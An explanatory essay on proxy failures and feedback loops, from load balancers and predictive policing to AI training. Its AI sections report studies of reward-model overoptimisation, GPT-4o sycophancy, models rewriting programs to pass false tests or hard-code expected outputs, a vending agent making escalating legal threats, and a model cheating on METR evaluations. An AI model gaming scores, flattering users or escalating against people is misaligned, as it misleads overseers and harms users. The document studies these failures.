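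The next failure involved *health checks*, the tests that AWS runs on its load balancers and the servers behind them. A load balancer distributes incoming connections among servers. The target is to send traffic only to machines that can handle it, and passing the test is the proxy. Early that morning, another backlog was delaying network settings, so new virtual machines were starting before theirs had fully arrived. The checking system brought some of these machines into service too soon, so some checks failed even though the load balancers and servers were healthy.

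A failed check took a machine out of service, and the next successful check brought it back. This constant switching put extra load on the checking system, which delayed its checks. The delays triggered an automatic rule that moves traffic away from an entire *availability zone*, a separate group of data centres. For load balancers that spanned several zones, the rule took working capacity out of service, and customers left with too little capacity had connection errors.

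In AWS's account, acting on the checks made the checking system less reliable, which led to larger removals. An engineer might expect the remaining servers to become overloaded and fail their own checks, but AWS does not describe that happening.

At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off the automatic rule and all the healthy machines came back into service, which ended the connection errors. They switched it on again at 2:09 p.m. Like the crew on the earlier Lion Air flight, who cut off the electric trim, the engineers stopped the automatic action without first repairing the signal. AWS is also adding a limit on how much capacity a single load balancer can remove in this way. AWS did not state in its summary how much healthy capacity the rule removed, so the strength of the loop is unknown.

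### Predictive policing

Some police forces have used software that predicts where crime will happen and sends patrols there. The aim is to prevent crime, but the software learns from recorded crime, which depends partly on where officers already are. If a patrol finds an offence that would otherwise have gone unrecorded, recorded crime rises in that area, and the software may then send more patrols there.

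Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To Predict and Serve?*, tested this with drug offences in Oakland, California. They used a published algorithm from the company PredPol, which divides a city into small squares and temporarily raises a square's predicted crime rate after each recorded offence there. It is related to the Hawkes process that Filimonov and Sornette fitted to price changes. Lum and Isaac estimated where people actually used drugs by combining a national survey with a simulated population that matched Oakland's. Estimated drug use was spread fairly widely across the city, while police records were concentrated in a few largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods.

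They then ran the algorithm on the police records for each day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents with patrols at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in the two groups. To study feedback, they assumed that patrols would increase recorded offences by 20% in the squares they visited. The gap between the predicted rates in those squares and elsewhere then kept growing.

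The first result shows that the algorithm reproduces the bias in the records. The growth over time depends on the 20% figure, which Lum and Isaac assumed and did not measure. PredPol has said that it does not use its software to predict drug offences.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), by Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, uses an even simpler model to show why the loop can run away. An urn holds red balls for neighbourhood A and black balls for neighbourhood B. Each day someone draws a ball, puts it back, and sends the patrol to the matching neighbourhood. If the patrol finds a crime, they add another ball of that colour to the urn.

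If both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate and the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run division of patrols is equally likely, from nearly all in A to nearly all in B. Chance finds in the first few days have a lasting effect because each one affects where the next patrol goes.

Unequal crime rates make the result worse. Suppose a patrol finds a crime on 60% of days in A and 50% of days in B. If patrols start out evenly divided, A receives 30 new balls for every 25 in B, or about 55% of the total. That split would be fair, since it matches the ratio of the crime rates. But once A has 55% of the patrols, it receives 59% of the new balls, and its share keeps rising. Ensign and colleagues prove that the neighbourhood with the higher rate eventually gets practically all the patrols, even if the difference is tiny. The total amount of policing in the model stays the same,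 but it becomes increasingly concentrated in one neighbourhood.

They also found a correction, which is to count a discovered crime only with a probability equal to the other neighbourhood's share of patrols. A find in a heavily patrolled area is then less likely to add a ball. This offsets the extra finds that come from extra patrols, so the long-run division of patrols matches the crime rates. Crimes that residents report also weaken the loop, because they enter the record without a patrol. Ensign and colleagues show that these reports do not remove the loop completely unless the police also correct for the crimes they discover.

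There is much less field evidence. Brantingham, Valasek and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, analysed a Los Angeles trial that randomly chose whether each day's patrol maps came from an algorithm or from human crime analysts. The ethnic make-up of those arrested did not differ significantly between the two. This suggests that replacing analysts with software did not make arrests more biased, although Brantingham and Mohler helped to found PredPol. The trial is a weak test of the feedback loop, because the analysts also worked from police records and could have had the same bias. It also compared individual days, whereas the loop takes time to build up.

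The Los Angeles software predicted burglary and car crime, which victims often report, so the record depends less on patrols than it does for drug offences. Patrols may also deter crime. *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (Mohler et al., 2015) estimated that patrols guided by the algorithm reduced crime by an average of 7.4%. If deterrence lowers recorded crime by more than discovery raises it, the loop corrects itself. Neither trial measured both effects over successive rounds of prediction. The bias in the records is therefore better established than the runaway growth, which only the models have shown.

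### Health-care cost as a measure of need

Many US hospitals and insurers run programmes that give extra help to patients with complex needs. They choose the patients using algorithms, and a common type predicts how much each patient's care will cost. Cost is a tempting proxy for medical need because sick people usually cost more and insurers already have the figures. But cost also depends on whether a sick person gets treatment.

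*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared one such algorithm's scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. The algorithm did not use race. But Black patients cost on average about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had poorer access to care. Their scores were therefore too low for how ill they were.

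The hospital automatically considered patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%. At that cut-off, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score. Black patients made up 17.7% of the patients above the cut-off. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that this share would have been 46.5% if the hospital had replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill.

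This proxy failure was serious and affected many more people than the Lion Air sensor did, but it did not escalate. The programme's size was roughly fixed, so a low score for one patient did not lead to a larger or repeated action. Places went to the wrong people at a fairly steady rate. The urn model also has a fixed number of patrols, but each patrol can add to the record that directs the next one. Obermeyer and colleagues reported no comparable effect of the programme on later scores. A slow feedback loop is possible, for example if patients in the programme received more treatment, cost more, and so kept their high scores, but the study was not designed to measure one.

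Most of the bias came from the choice of proxy. The researchers worked with the algorithm's manufacturer to try a version that predicted a combination of health and cost instead of cost alone. In a national dataset of about 3.7 million patients, Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, and the new version reduced this excess illness by 84%. The original algorithm had predicted cost about equally well for both groups, so comparing its scores only with later costs would have shown almost nothing wrong.

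## How do AI models and agents go wrong on a proxy?

The hospital's algorithm used a poor proxy, but nobody was trying to raise patients' scores. Developers of AI language models do try to raise scores, since they train a model by repeatedly adjusting it to make its answers score higher. A model can also go wrong after training, as part of an *agent*, a program that repeatedly calls the model, carries out the actions it selects and gives it the results. The model itself doesn't change, but a bad score or reading can still lead the agent to repeat its actions or take larger ones. A training fault affects everyone who uses the model, while an agent's failure usually develops within a single task.

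### How developers train a model on human approval

Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, so developers build a substitute from human choices. They have a language model write two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. After collecting thousands of these comparisons, they train a second model, the *reward model*, to give each answer a score that predicts the choices. The usual formula is

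probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The prediction is 50% when A and B have equal scores, 73% when A leads by one point, and 95% when A leads by three.

Developers can use these scores in two main ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model writes n answers and a program returns the one with the highest score. In *reinforcement learning*, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The cycle then repeats with the adjusted model.

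The target is a helpful answer, the proxy is predicted human approval, and the signal is the score of each answer. Because a rule to keep raising a score has no stopping point, developers limit how far the model can move from where it started. They usually measure this distance by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which takes the natural logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become and averages it over the new model's answers. A model that always gives an answer it used to give one time in ten has moved by ln 10, or about 2.3 units (called nats). Many training programs penalize this distance by subtracting from the score.

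### A rising score and worsening answers

Finding out when the score stops tracking quality would take a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the OpenAI researchers Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the answer with the higher gold score as the better one, and trained smaller proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and checked its answers with the gold model.

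The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β ln d)

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. Both depend on the method, the proxy's size, and the amount of training data. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. A developer who stops halfway to the peak gets three-quarters of the possible gain, so stopping early loses little compared with going too far. The reinforcement-learning curve falls more gently and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the distance to its peak.

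Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt. They then tested it with 60,000 answers, and its prediction held. Larger proxies and more data gave better gold scores, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any distance. It had much the same effect as stopping training earlier, although they warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

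Unlike a person, the gold model never gives inconsistent labels. The experiment is good evidence for the shape of the curves, but the values of α and β are unlikely to hold for human judges. The experiment also narrows down why the gold score fell. If the proxy's errors had been independent bell-curve noise, which causes regressional failure, the gold score would have kept rising with the proxy score, only more slowly.

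### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the result depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat the quality of possible answers as random draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If developers have M comparisons and let the model move by at most K nats, the average gain in quality is at most

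σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Letting the model move further therefore helps only until K reaches the logarithm of the relevant data. The formula reflects a general fact about selection. The best of m draws from a bell curve lies roughly √(2 ln m) standard deviations above average, so each further improvement takes many more draws. Once data are the limit, doubling the maximum gain means going from 1,000 relevant comparisons to about 8 trillion.

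Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, used it to choose among up to 8,192 answers per prompt, and recorded the highest average gold score. The square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons accounted for 95 to 99% of the variation in that score. The plain logarithm did about equally well in several of the tests, so the exact formula is uncertain, but the gain clearly grew much more slowly than the amount of data or even its square root. They only selected or reweighted existing answers, without retraining the language model, and used no human judges.

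Gao and colleagues correctly predicted a curve far beyond their data, but only because they had a gold score from which to estimate α and β. A developer whose target is the satisfaction of real users has no such score, and can use the research to infer the curve's probable shape but not where it peaks. The results therefore conflict less than they seem to with the argument by Maier and colleagues that nobody can locate the point of failure in advance.

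### When errors are rare and enormous

In the theory of Aouad and colleagues, the best proxy is the most accurate estimate that the data allow, so optimising too far brings no further gain but does no damage. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider worse errors. They again treat the score as the sum of the goal (here, usefulness) and an error, and ask how common very large errors are. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding a value t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. A power law has this property, while a bell curve does not, so it is *light-tailed*.

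The difference matters because of the KL penalty. Suppose training makes the model give answers with an error above t a small fraction a of the time. The average score then rises by at least about a × t. If the original model gave such answers with probability q, the KL divergence from the original model is about a × ln(a/q).

For a power law with q = 1/t², setting t = 1,000 and a = 1% raises the average score by at least 10 points and adds less than 0.1 nats to the penalty. With t = 1,000,000 and a = 0.001%, the score rises just as much, but the penalty grows by less than 0.0002 nats. Users get practically no benefit because almost all the answers stay the same. With a bell curve, q is roughly e^(−t²/2), and a gain of a × t adds about a × t²/2 nats to the penalty, or about t/2 nats per point. The penalty per point therefore increases with the size of the error being exploited.

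Kwa and colleagues prove the general result that if the error is heavy-tailed and usefulness is not, a model can reach an arbitrarily high score while staying as close as one likes to the original model and being no more useful. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*. If error and usefulness are both light-tailed and independent, and usefulness has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty for moving away from the original makes the model more useful without limit.

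"Catastrophic" here means only that the benefit disappears. Kwa and colleagues also study an optimiser that accepts any answer scoring above a cut-off. If the error is independent of usefulness and has a sufficiently heavier tail than usefulness does, raising the cut-off eventually brings the average usefulness of accepted answers back to that of unselected ones. The average cannot fall below that level, because a more useful answer is always at least as likely to pass as a less useful one. But raising the cut-off can lose gains that a lower one achieved, which fits the earlier finding that score and goal can be negatively correlated among the top scores.

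The optimised model can be worse than the original only if the error depends on usefulness in some way. Suppose each informative word in a 200-word summary adds one point to both quality and score, while each word of confident padding adds 1.2 points to the score and nothing to quality. A summary with 150 informative words and 50 words of padding has a quality of 150 and scores 210, while one made entirely of padding has a quality of zero and scores 240. No error here is rare or enormous, but padding takes up space that information would have filled. Kwa and colleagues mention such trade-offs as a way extreme optimisation can reduce usefulness.

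Kwa and colleagues also checked two open reward models for heavy tails. The scores of 16,000 answers written by a language model roughly followed a bell curve, and results for random text were mostly consistent with light tails. They then used a search program to find text with unusually high scores. Giving the best text it found in 1% of cases would have required over 13 nats and raised the average score by only about 0.02 points. Heavy tails were therefore probably not a problem for these two models, though the tests measured the whole score, not the error alone. They think that errors in practice are probably not independent of usefulness. This lack of independence would also be the more likely explanation for the falling gold scores in the 2022 experiment.

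### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million users a week. The updated model was *sycophantic*. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the sycophancy. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

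OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes a combination of changes. OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals at once. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to how the model handled memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thinks the users' ratings probably amplified the shift, because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, but it does not name them as the only cause.

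A small change in weights can have a large effect. In an invented example, the main signal gives a flattering answer −1 and users' ratings give it +3, while a plain answer gets 0 from both. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and users' ratings have 20%, the flattering answer's combined score is −0.2 and training discourages flattery. At 70% and 30%, the score is +0.2, so training makes flattery more common for as long as it scores higher than the plain answer. OpenAI did not publish its actual weights, so outsiders cannot tell how much each change contributed.

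Before the release, the new model did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and a small number of users liked it in a trial. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI went ahead because the trial users liked the model, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the update had added to training. If users reward flattery in the moment, a flattering model will do well both in training and in such a trial, so the trial was a poor check for sycophancy.

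This was clearly a proxy failure, and training on the ratings probably made it worse. The failure did not compound over several updates. It could have if OpenAI had trained the next version on ratings of the flattering model, but OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

### Essays revised for an automated judge

A model's output can also drift towards what a flawed score rewards without any retraining. Developers often have one copy of a model write something and another copy judge it, then send the comments back for revision. Pan, He and colleagues tested this on 23 college application essays in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024). GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, both now old models, acted as both author and judge through five rounds of revision. Three people also graded each version on the same 1–10 scale, and none of them saw two versions of the same essay.

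With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation kept improving by both measures. On the other criteria, such as the depth of ideas, the human scores levelled off after one revision or later declined. A program that kept revising while the judge's score was high would have continued after the essays stopped improving.

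Another copy of the judge graded each essay without seeing the earlier conversation, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. So the model could judge the essays reasonably well, and the problem arose during the repeated exchange. The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was clear only when author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds. Pan and colleagues suggest that the two copies then misread the grading criteria in the same way. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller, and the human scores rose in the later rounds.

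### Programs revised to pass a false test

Models that write software usually get feedback from tests, which look more objective than an essay grade. Each test gives a program some input and compares its output with the expected one. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 184 programming problems and swapped the expected outputs of two tests in each, so that a correct program would fail both. The model saw one failing test after each attempt and could revise its program for up to eight turns.

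Once a program is correct, only the false tests can fail, so the feedback keeps showing a failure for as long as the program stays correct. As with the thermostat in the strong draught, the right action cannot satisfy the signal. But the heater only made the room hotter, whereas here each revision can break a program that already worked.

All six models had fewer correct programs after repeated revision, and the largest drop for most came at the first turn. GPT-5 tended to change its program to fit the latest test, then undo the change when a correct test failed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got steadily worse from turn to turn, although it kept improving when all the tests were correct. Chen and colleagues found harmful revisions by Claude on 57 problems and by GPT-5 on 30.

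For most models, the most common error was to reinterpret the problem so that the false test seemed right. Writing code that recognised a test's input and returned the expected output was rarer, except in Qwen3 8B after reinforcement learning on programming problems, where it made up about half of the harmful revisions. That training raised Qwen3 8B's total number of harmful revisions from 229 to 855, and similar training raised a second small model's total from 61 to 196. A model that writes more correct programs has more of them to harmfully revise, but this is unlikely to explain the whole increase, because the share of problems with correct tests that the models solved rose by only about a fifth for Qwen3 8B and a half for the second model.

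GPT-5 did the counting and agreed with the researchers on 47 of the 50 examples they had classified by hand. The tests were deliberately made wrong, so the results show how models react to false feedback but not how often they encounter it in ordinary work.

### A vending machine and a late delivery

Agents that run longer can escalate much further. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had language models manage a simulated vending-machine business. Each agent started with $500 and paid a $2 daily fee. It ordered goods by e-mail and told a second agent when to fill the machine. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages.

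When an agent placed an order, it received a confirmation with an expected delivery date. Several models assumed the goods had arrived by the morning of that date, although they could arrive later in the day. The second agent then reported that it had nothing to put in the machine. The models could have solved the problem by waiting for the delivery e-mail or checking the stock again later.

In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku checked the stock only once, before the goods arrived, and then wrongly accused the supplier of taking its money without delivering. It wrote to him every day with stronger demands. At first it gave him 30 days to respond before it would take legal action. By the end it was giving him one second and demanding $30,926.50 over an order worth $272.50.

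The shortest run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a more capable model, began with the same misreading. The agent also mistakenly believed that ten days without sales meant failure, when the simulation actually ended a run after ten days of unpaid fees. It announced that it had closed the business, and when the $2 fee kept appearing, it reported the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime. The fee record was accurate, but because the agent wrongly assumed the business no longer existed, it interpreted each new charge as another theft.

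The goods had already arrived, so the threats could not affect the delivery, and the loop gain through it in the two-line model was zero. But the agent's own messages may have formed a second loop. At each step the model received up to 30,000 word fragments of its recent history as input, and its own accusations made up more and more of that history. Backlund and Petersson did not test this explanation. They found that GPT-4o mini performed worse with a longer memory, but the day a model's sales stopped had little to do with when its memory filled up.

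Models can break down like this in some runs and still do well on average. Sonnet finished with $2,218 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task, but it sold nothing in its worst run. These models date from 2024 and early 2025. *AutoVend* (2026) lists two successors to the test, one that lasts a simulated year and one in which several agents compete. It also notes that it is hard to tell from final results alone why an agent succeeds or fails. Higher scores on the successors would therefore not show that newer models have stopped making this mistake.

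### A test result that depends on how one counts cheating

Cheating by a model can also mislead people trying to measure its abilities. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a person would need. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR uses over 100 programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. It normally counts an attempt as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole.

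In June 2026 METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected rate of cheating than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimate therefore depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts. Research & Development World gives the three results:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
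| Leave them out | 71 hours (range 13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

Counting the attempts as failures assumes the model could not have done those tasks honestly, and counting them as successes assumes it could. Leaving them out removes most of the evidence on some of the longest tasks, which explains the very wide range. METR considered none of the figures robust. It had access to the model's internal reasoning, which should help detect cheating, but OpenAI reviewed and approved METR's post before publication.

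The problem did not escalate in these tests, but it could if someone acted on the score. If a company used the highest figure to decide how much unsupervised work to give the model, it would be relying partly on the model's skill at getting around the rules. If the company also trained later models to do well on similar tests, it might reward the cheating and make the score even less reliable.

### How far the comparison with a trading program goes

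The selling program of 2010 kept selling 9% of volume after volume had stopped indicating liquidity. Some of the AI systems failed in the same way. The vending agents relied on a delivery date that was only an estimate, and the models that revised correct programs relied on tests that are normally right. In each case, the system kept following a rule that usually works after the rule's assumption had failed. A second, accurate source, such as the actual stock or the original problem statement, was available but did not change what the system did.

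The comparison fails when a system searches for high scores. The selling program encountered misleading volume only because the market changed, not because it was searching for it. A best-of-n program with 60,000 answers gives the reward model 60,000 chances to make a mistake, then returns the answer that scored highest. It will find mistakes that a random check would almost certainly miss. Reinforcement learning also finds them by trial and error, and then makes the answers that trigger them more common. Neither process requires the model to detect that the score is wrong.

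A capable agent may also work out how the score is produced, which no trading program in the earlier cases did. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's August 2026 report on the incident found that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the evaluation's scorer worked.

More capable models do not always exploit a proxy more. GPT-4 had a smaller gap than GPT-3.5 in the essay experiment, and in the 2022 reward-model study a larger language model did not over-optimise more than a smaller one. But reinforcement learning increased harmful revisions in both programming models, and a recent, highly capable model had the highest cheating rate METR had detected. Perhaps ability helps a model understand what people want, while training on a flawed score teaches it to act on the score instead. The studies used different tasks and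 measures, so comparing them cannot confirm this.

Searching also makes ordinary tests of a proxy less informative. A reward model that agrees with people on 95% of typical answers may still be wrong about most of the answers an optimiser selects, because the optimiser picks answers with unusually high scores.

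## How can a failing proxy be detected in time?

Designers use a proxy because the target is slow, expensive or impossible to measure, which also makes it hard to notice when the proxy fails. A video company deciding this week whether to keep a new feature looks at viewing time, because it would take a year to see which subscribers leave. The same delay prevents it from quickly checking whether viewing time still predicts subscriptions. Designers therefore have to rely on partial information, such as another imperfect measure, a few direct measurements of the target, or an experiment on the system itself.

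Detection also has to be fast. The E-mini fell for 13 minutes, Knight Capital's router traded for 45 minutes, and MCAS could issue a new command five seconds after a pilot's correction, so an alarm that took an hour would have come too late in all three cases.

### Comparing the signal with another measure

Comparing a proxy with a second measure is often the easiest way to check it. On 6 May 2010, market depth collapsed while trading volume soared, so a program that compared the two could have stopped selling. Boeing's redesigned MCAS also compares two sensors.

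Comparing two measures works only if they go wrong for different reasons. Suppose a sensor gives a false reading on one flight in 10,000. If two such sensors fail independently, both will be wrong on one flight in 100 million. But if one failure in twenty has a cause that affects both sensors, such as ice or the same faulty repair, both will be wrong on about one flight in 200,000, which is 500 times as often. If the two errors are similar, the comparison will show nothing unusual.

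Trading volume and order-book depth are a fairly good check on each other, because the false orders used in spoofing distort depth but not volume. Several reward models trained on the same human choices are a weaker check, because they can share the same mistakes.

A disagreement between measures doesn't show which one is wrong, and it helps only if it leads to action. Knight had a record that its customers' orders were complete, but that record never reached the router.

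### Measuring the target on a random sample

Some targets are too expensive to measure every time but can be measured occasionally. A hospital that selects patients by predicted cost could have doctors fully assess 200 randomly chosen patients a year. The sample has to include patients the algorithm would reject, because they include the sickest people it overlooks. A police force could send a small share of its patrols to randomly chosen areas, so part of its crime record would not depend on earlier predictions.

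For a system that searches for high scores, developers should draw the sample from the answers that the search selects.

Small samples are good at finding common failures, but rare ones are much harder to find. If 5% of a system's decisions are normally bad, a random sample of 200 will usually show between 2% and 8%, so a rise to 15% would stand out. But if one decision in 1,000 is disastrous, a sample of 200 has only an 18% chance of containing one, and the developers would need to sample about 3,000 for a 95% chance.

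Sampling also takes as long as the target outcome takes to occur. If the target is whether customers stay for a year, each result arrives a year after the customer joins. And a large seller can't measure how much the market will absorb without selling.

### Watching for a change in the relationship

Both kinds of check produce a series of differences between the signal and something more trustworthy. An engineer can monitor these differences for a lasting change. Monitoring the signal alone is less useful because a failed signal can look normal. For example, a thermostat stuck at 19°C never shows an unusual reading.

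A simple approach is to raise an alarm whenever one difference is extreme, but this misses small changes that persist. The *cumulative-sum rule* adds up the differences instead:

S = max(0, previous S + deviation − k)

The deviation is how far the latest difference lies above its usual value, in standard deviations (a measure of its normal spread). The allowance k makes S drift back to zero when nothing has changed. The alarm goes off when S passes a threshold h. *Statistical Process Control* (2026), a set of slides from the University of the Aegean, recommends setting k to half the shift one wants to catch and notes that this gives the shortest delay of any such rule with the same rate of false alarms. A common choice is k = 0.5 and h = 5, which suits a shift of one standard deviation.

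Suppose the owner of the heated room puts a second thermometer by the sofa and records each hour how much higher it reads than the wall sensor. After the third reading, a weak draught starts to cool the wall sensor.

| Reading | Deviation | S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
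| 9 | 0.4 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 5.2 (alarm) |

The rule raises an alarm seven readings after the draught begins, even though no single deviation reaches two standard deviations. The owner can also estimate when the change happened and how large it is. S was last at zero at reading 2, so the change probably began soon afterwards, and the average deviation since then is 1.15.

The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* works through a similar case with simulated data. The average shifts by about 1.3 standard deviations at the eighth reading, and the rule raises an alarm at the twelfth. A chart that reacts only to single readings more than three standard deviations from normal raises no alarm on any of the 15 readings.

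Standard tables show how the threshold trades delay against false alarms. These averages for k = 0.5 come from the statistical software company SAS:

| h | Readings between false alarms | Delay for a shift of 1 standard deviation | Delay for a shift of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 335 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 931 | 10.4 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 2,553 | 12.4 | 4.7 |

Raising h from 5 to 6 delays detection by two readings and makes false alarms almost three times rarer. These figures are for a rule that detects shifts in one direction. Textbooks often list 465 instead of 931 because their rule uses a second sum to detect downward shifts, which doubles the rate of false alarms.

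The single-reading chart gives a false alarm every 370 readings on average and takes about 44 readings to detect a shift of one standard deviation. It detects a shift of three standard deviations slightly faster than the cumulative sum chart, in 2.0 readings rather than 2.6, so engineers often use both. After a repair, they can also start the cumulative sum S at half the alarm threshold h, so that the chart signals sooner if the repair failed. With h = 5, this cuts the average delay for a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 readings to about 6.4 and barely changes the false alarm rate.

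Whether ten readings is fast enough depends on how often they arrive. With one reading a minute, a rule that compared volume with depth on 6 May 2010 would have taken about ten minutes to detect a shift of one standard deviation, and the whole fall lasted 13 minutes. It would have detected a shift of three standard deviations in under three minutes. In ordinary trading, it would have raised a false alarm about every two and a half trading days. Readings every second would shorten the delay, but the same threshold would then produce a false alarm every 16 minutes.

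These figures assume that the readings are independent, follow a bell curve, and have a known normal level. Market data break all three assumptions, and false alarms would be more frequent because turbulent minutes tend to cluster. The rule also can't detect a proxy that was already wrong when the normal level was recorded. If the engineer keeps updating that level, a slow drift may never trigger the alarm.

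### Making small random changes

When a system's actions affect its signal, passive monitoring can't easily separate the effect of those actions from other influences. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) proposes an experiment that can. The paper's example is a search engine that predicts which results are news, partly from how often people click on them. If the engine features the results it predicts to be news, more people click on them, which raises the next prediction.

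In the experiment, the engineers add a small random number to each prediction before the rest of the system uses it. They then check whether the next prediction depends on the random number. Nothing else in the world is related to that number, so any dependence must come from feedback. If the effect is proportional, its size is

feedback = covariance of the noise and the next prediction ÷ variance of the noise

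This is the loop gain of the two-line model. If adding 0.1 to today's prediction raises tomorrow's by 0.03 on average, the gain is 0.3. Unlike Hardt's method of dividing successive changes, the experiment works even when outside influences vary, because those influences don't vary with the noise.

The difficulty is precision. The standard error of the estimate is roughly

natural variation in the next prediction ÷ (size of the noise × √number of predictions)

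If the noise is a tenth as large as the natural variation, the standard error is 0.1 with 10,000 predictions and 0.01 with a million. Engineers can reduce it further by first subtracting the part of each day's prediction that they can forecast from the previous day's. If that removes three-quarters of the variance, the standard error halves, which would otherwise take four times as much data.

Wager and colleagues tested a more general version, which allows for curves and jumps, on about 100,000 records from a classifier in use at a search engine. They added artificial feedback to the historical data, using half a dozen rules that deliberately violated one of the method's assumptions, and the method still recovered the feedback's approximate shape. The test shows that the method can find realistic feedback, but not that the search engine had any. The researchers wanted an early warning because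 engineers were about to connect the classifier more closely to other predictive systems.

The method misses feedback that raises every prediction by the same amount, because such feedback doesn't vary with the noise. *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015), which describes the same approach, also assumes that feedback depends only on the latest prediction, so the method could miss an effect that builds up over several rounds. Other engineering teams must receive only the noisy predictions, because the method can't detect feedback through systems that use the original values.

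Small changes also show only how the system behaves near its current state. Changes made on a quiet day would not reveal the runaway retries in the simulated server.

A single large sale is too short for this kind of experiment. Suppose a program sells about 3,600 contracts a minute, randomly varies that rate by 360, and trades in a market whose volume normally varies by 10,000 contracts a minute. After 20 minutes, the estimate of how many contracts of market volume each contract sold adds has a standard error of about 6. For a program selling 9% of volume, that is too imprecise to distinguish a harmless effect of 1 from a runaway effect of 11. After 20,000 minutes, or about 50 trading days, the standard error falls to about 0.2, but the estimate describes those 50 days rather than a crash.

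Deliberately changing a system can also expose a stuck signal. If someone briefly turns up the heater and the thermostat's reading doesn't rise, the sensor is probably faulty. In other systems, such changes may be unacceptable, as when an airliner's software would have to be tested by moving the stabilizer at random.

### VPIN, a disputed warning of the Flash Crash

Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2010), in *The Microstructure of the ‘Flash Crash’*, said that their measure, the Volume-Synchronized Probability of Informed Trading (VPIN), rose in the hours and days before the crash. Market makers lose money when they trade with people who know more than they do, so heavily one-sided orders may lead them to suspect that this is happening and withdraw. Easley and colleagues call such orders *toxic*.

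To calculate it for the E-mini, one divides trading into blocks of equal volume, typically 40,000 contracts, or about a fiftieth of an average day. For each block,

imbalance = |contracts bought − contracts sold| ÷ contracts in the block

where "bought" means that the buyer set off the trade, and "sold" that the seller did. VPIN is the average imbalance over the last 50 blocks, and lies between 0 and 1. In the original version, all trades in a minute count as purchases if the price rose in that minute and as sales if it fell. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2012), in *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High Frequency World*, replaced this with a *bulk volume* method, which splits each minute's volume according to the size of the price change.

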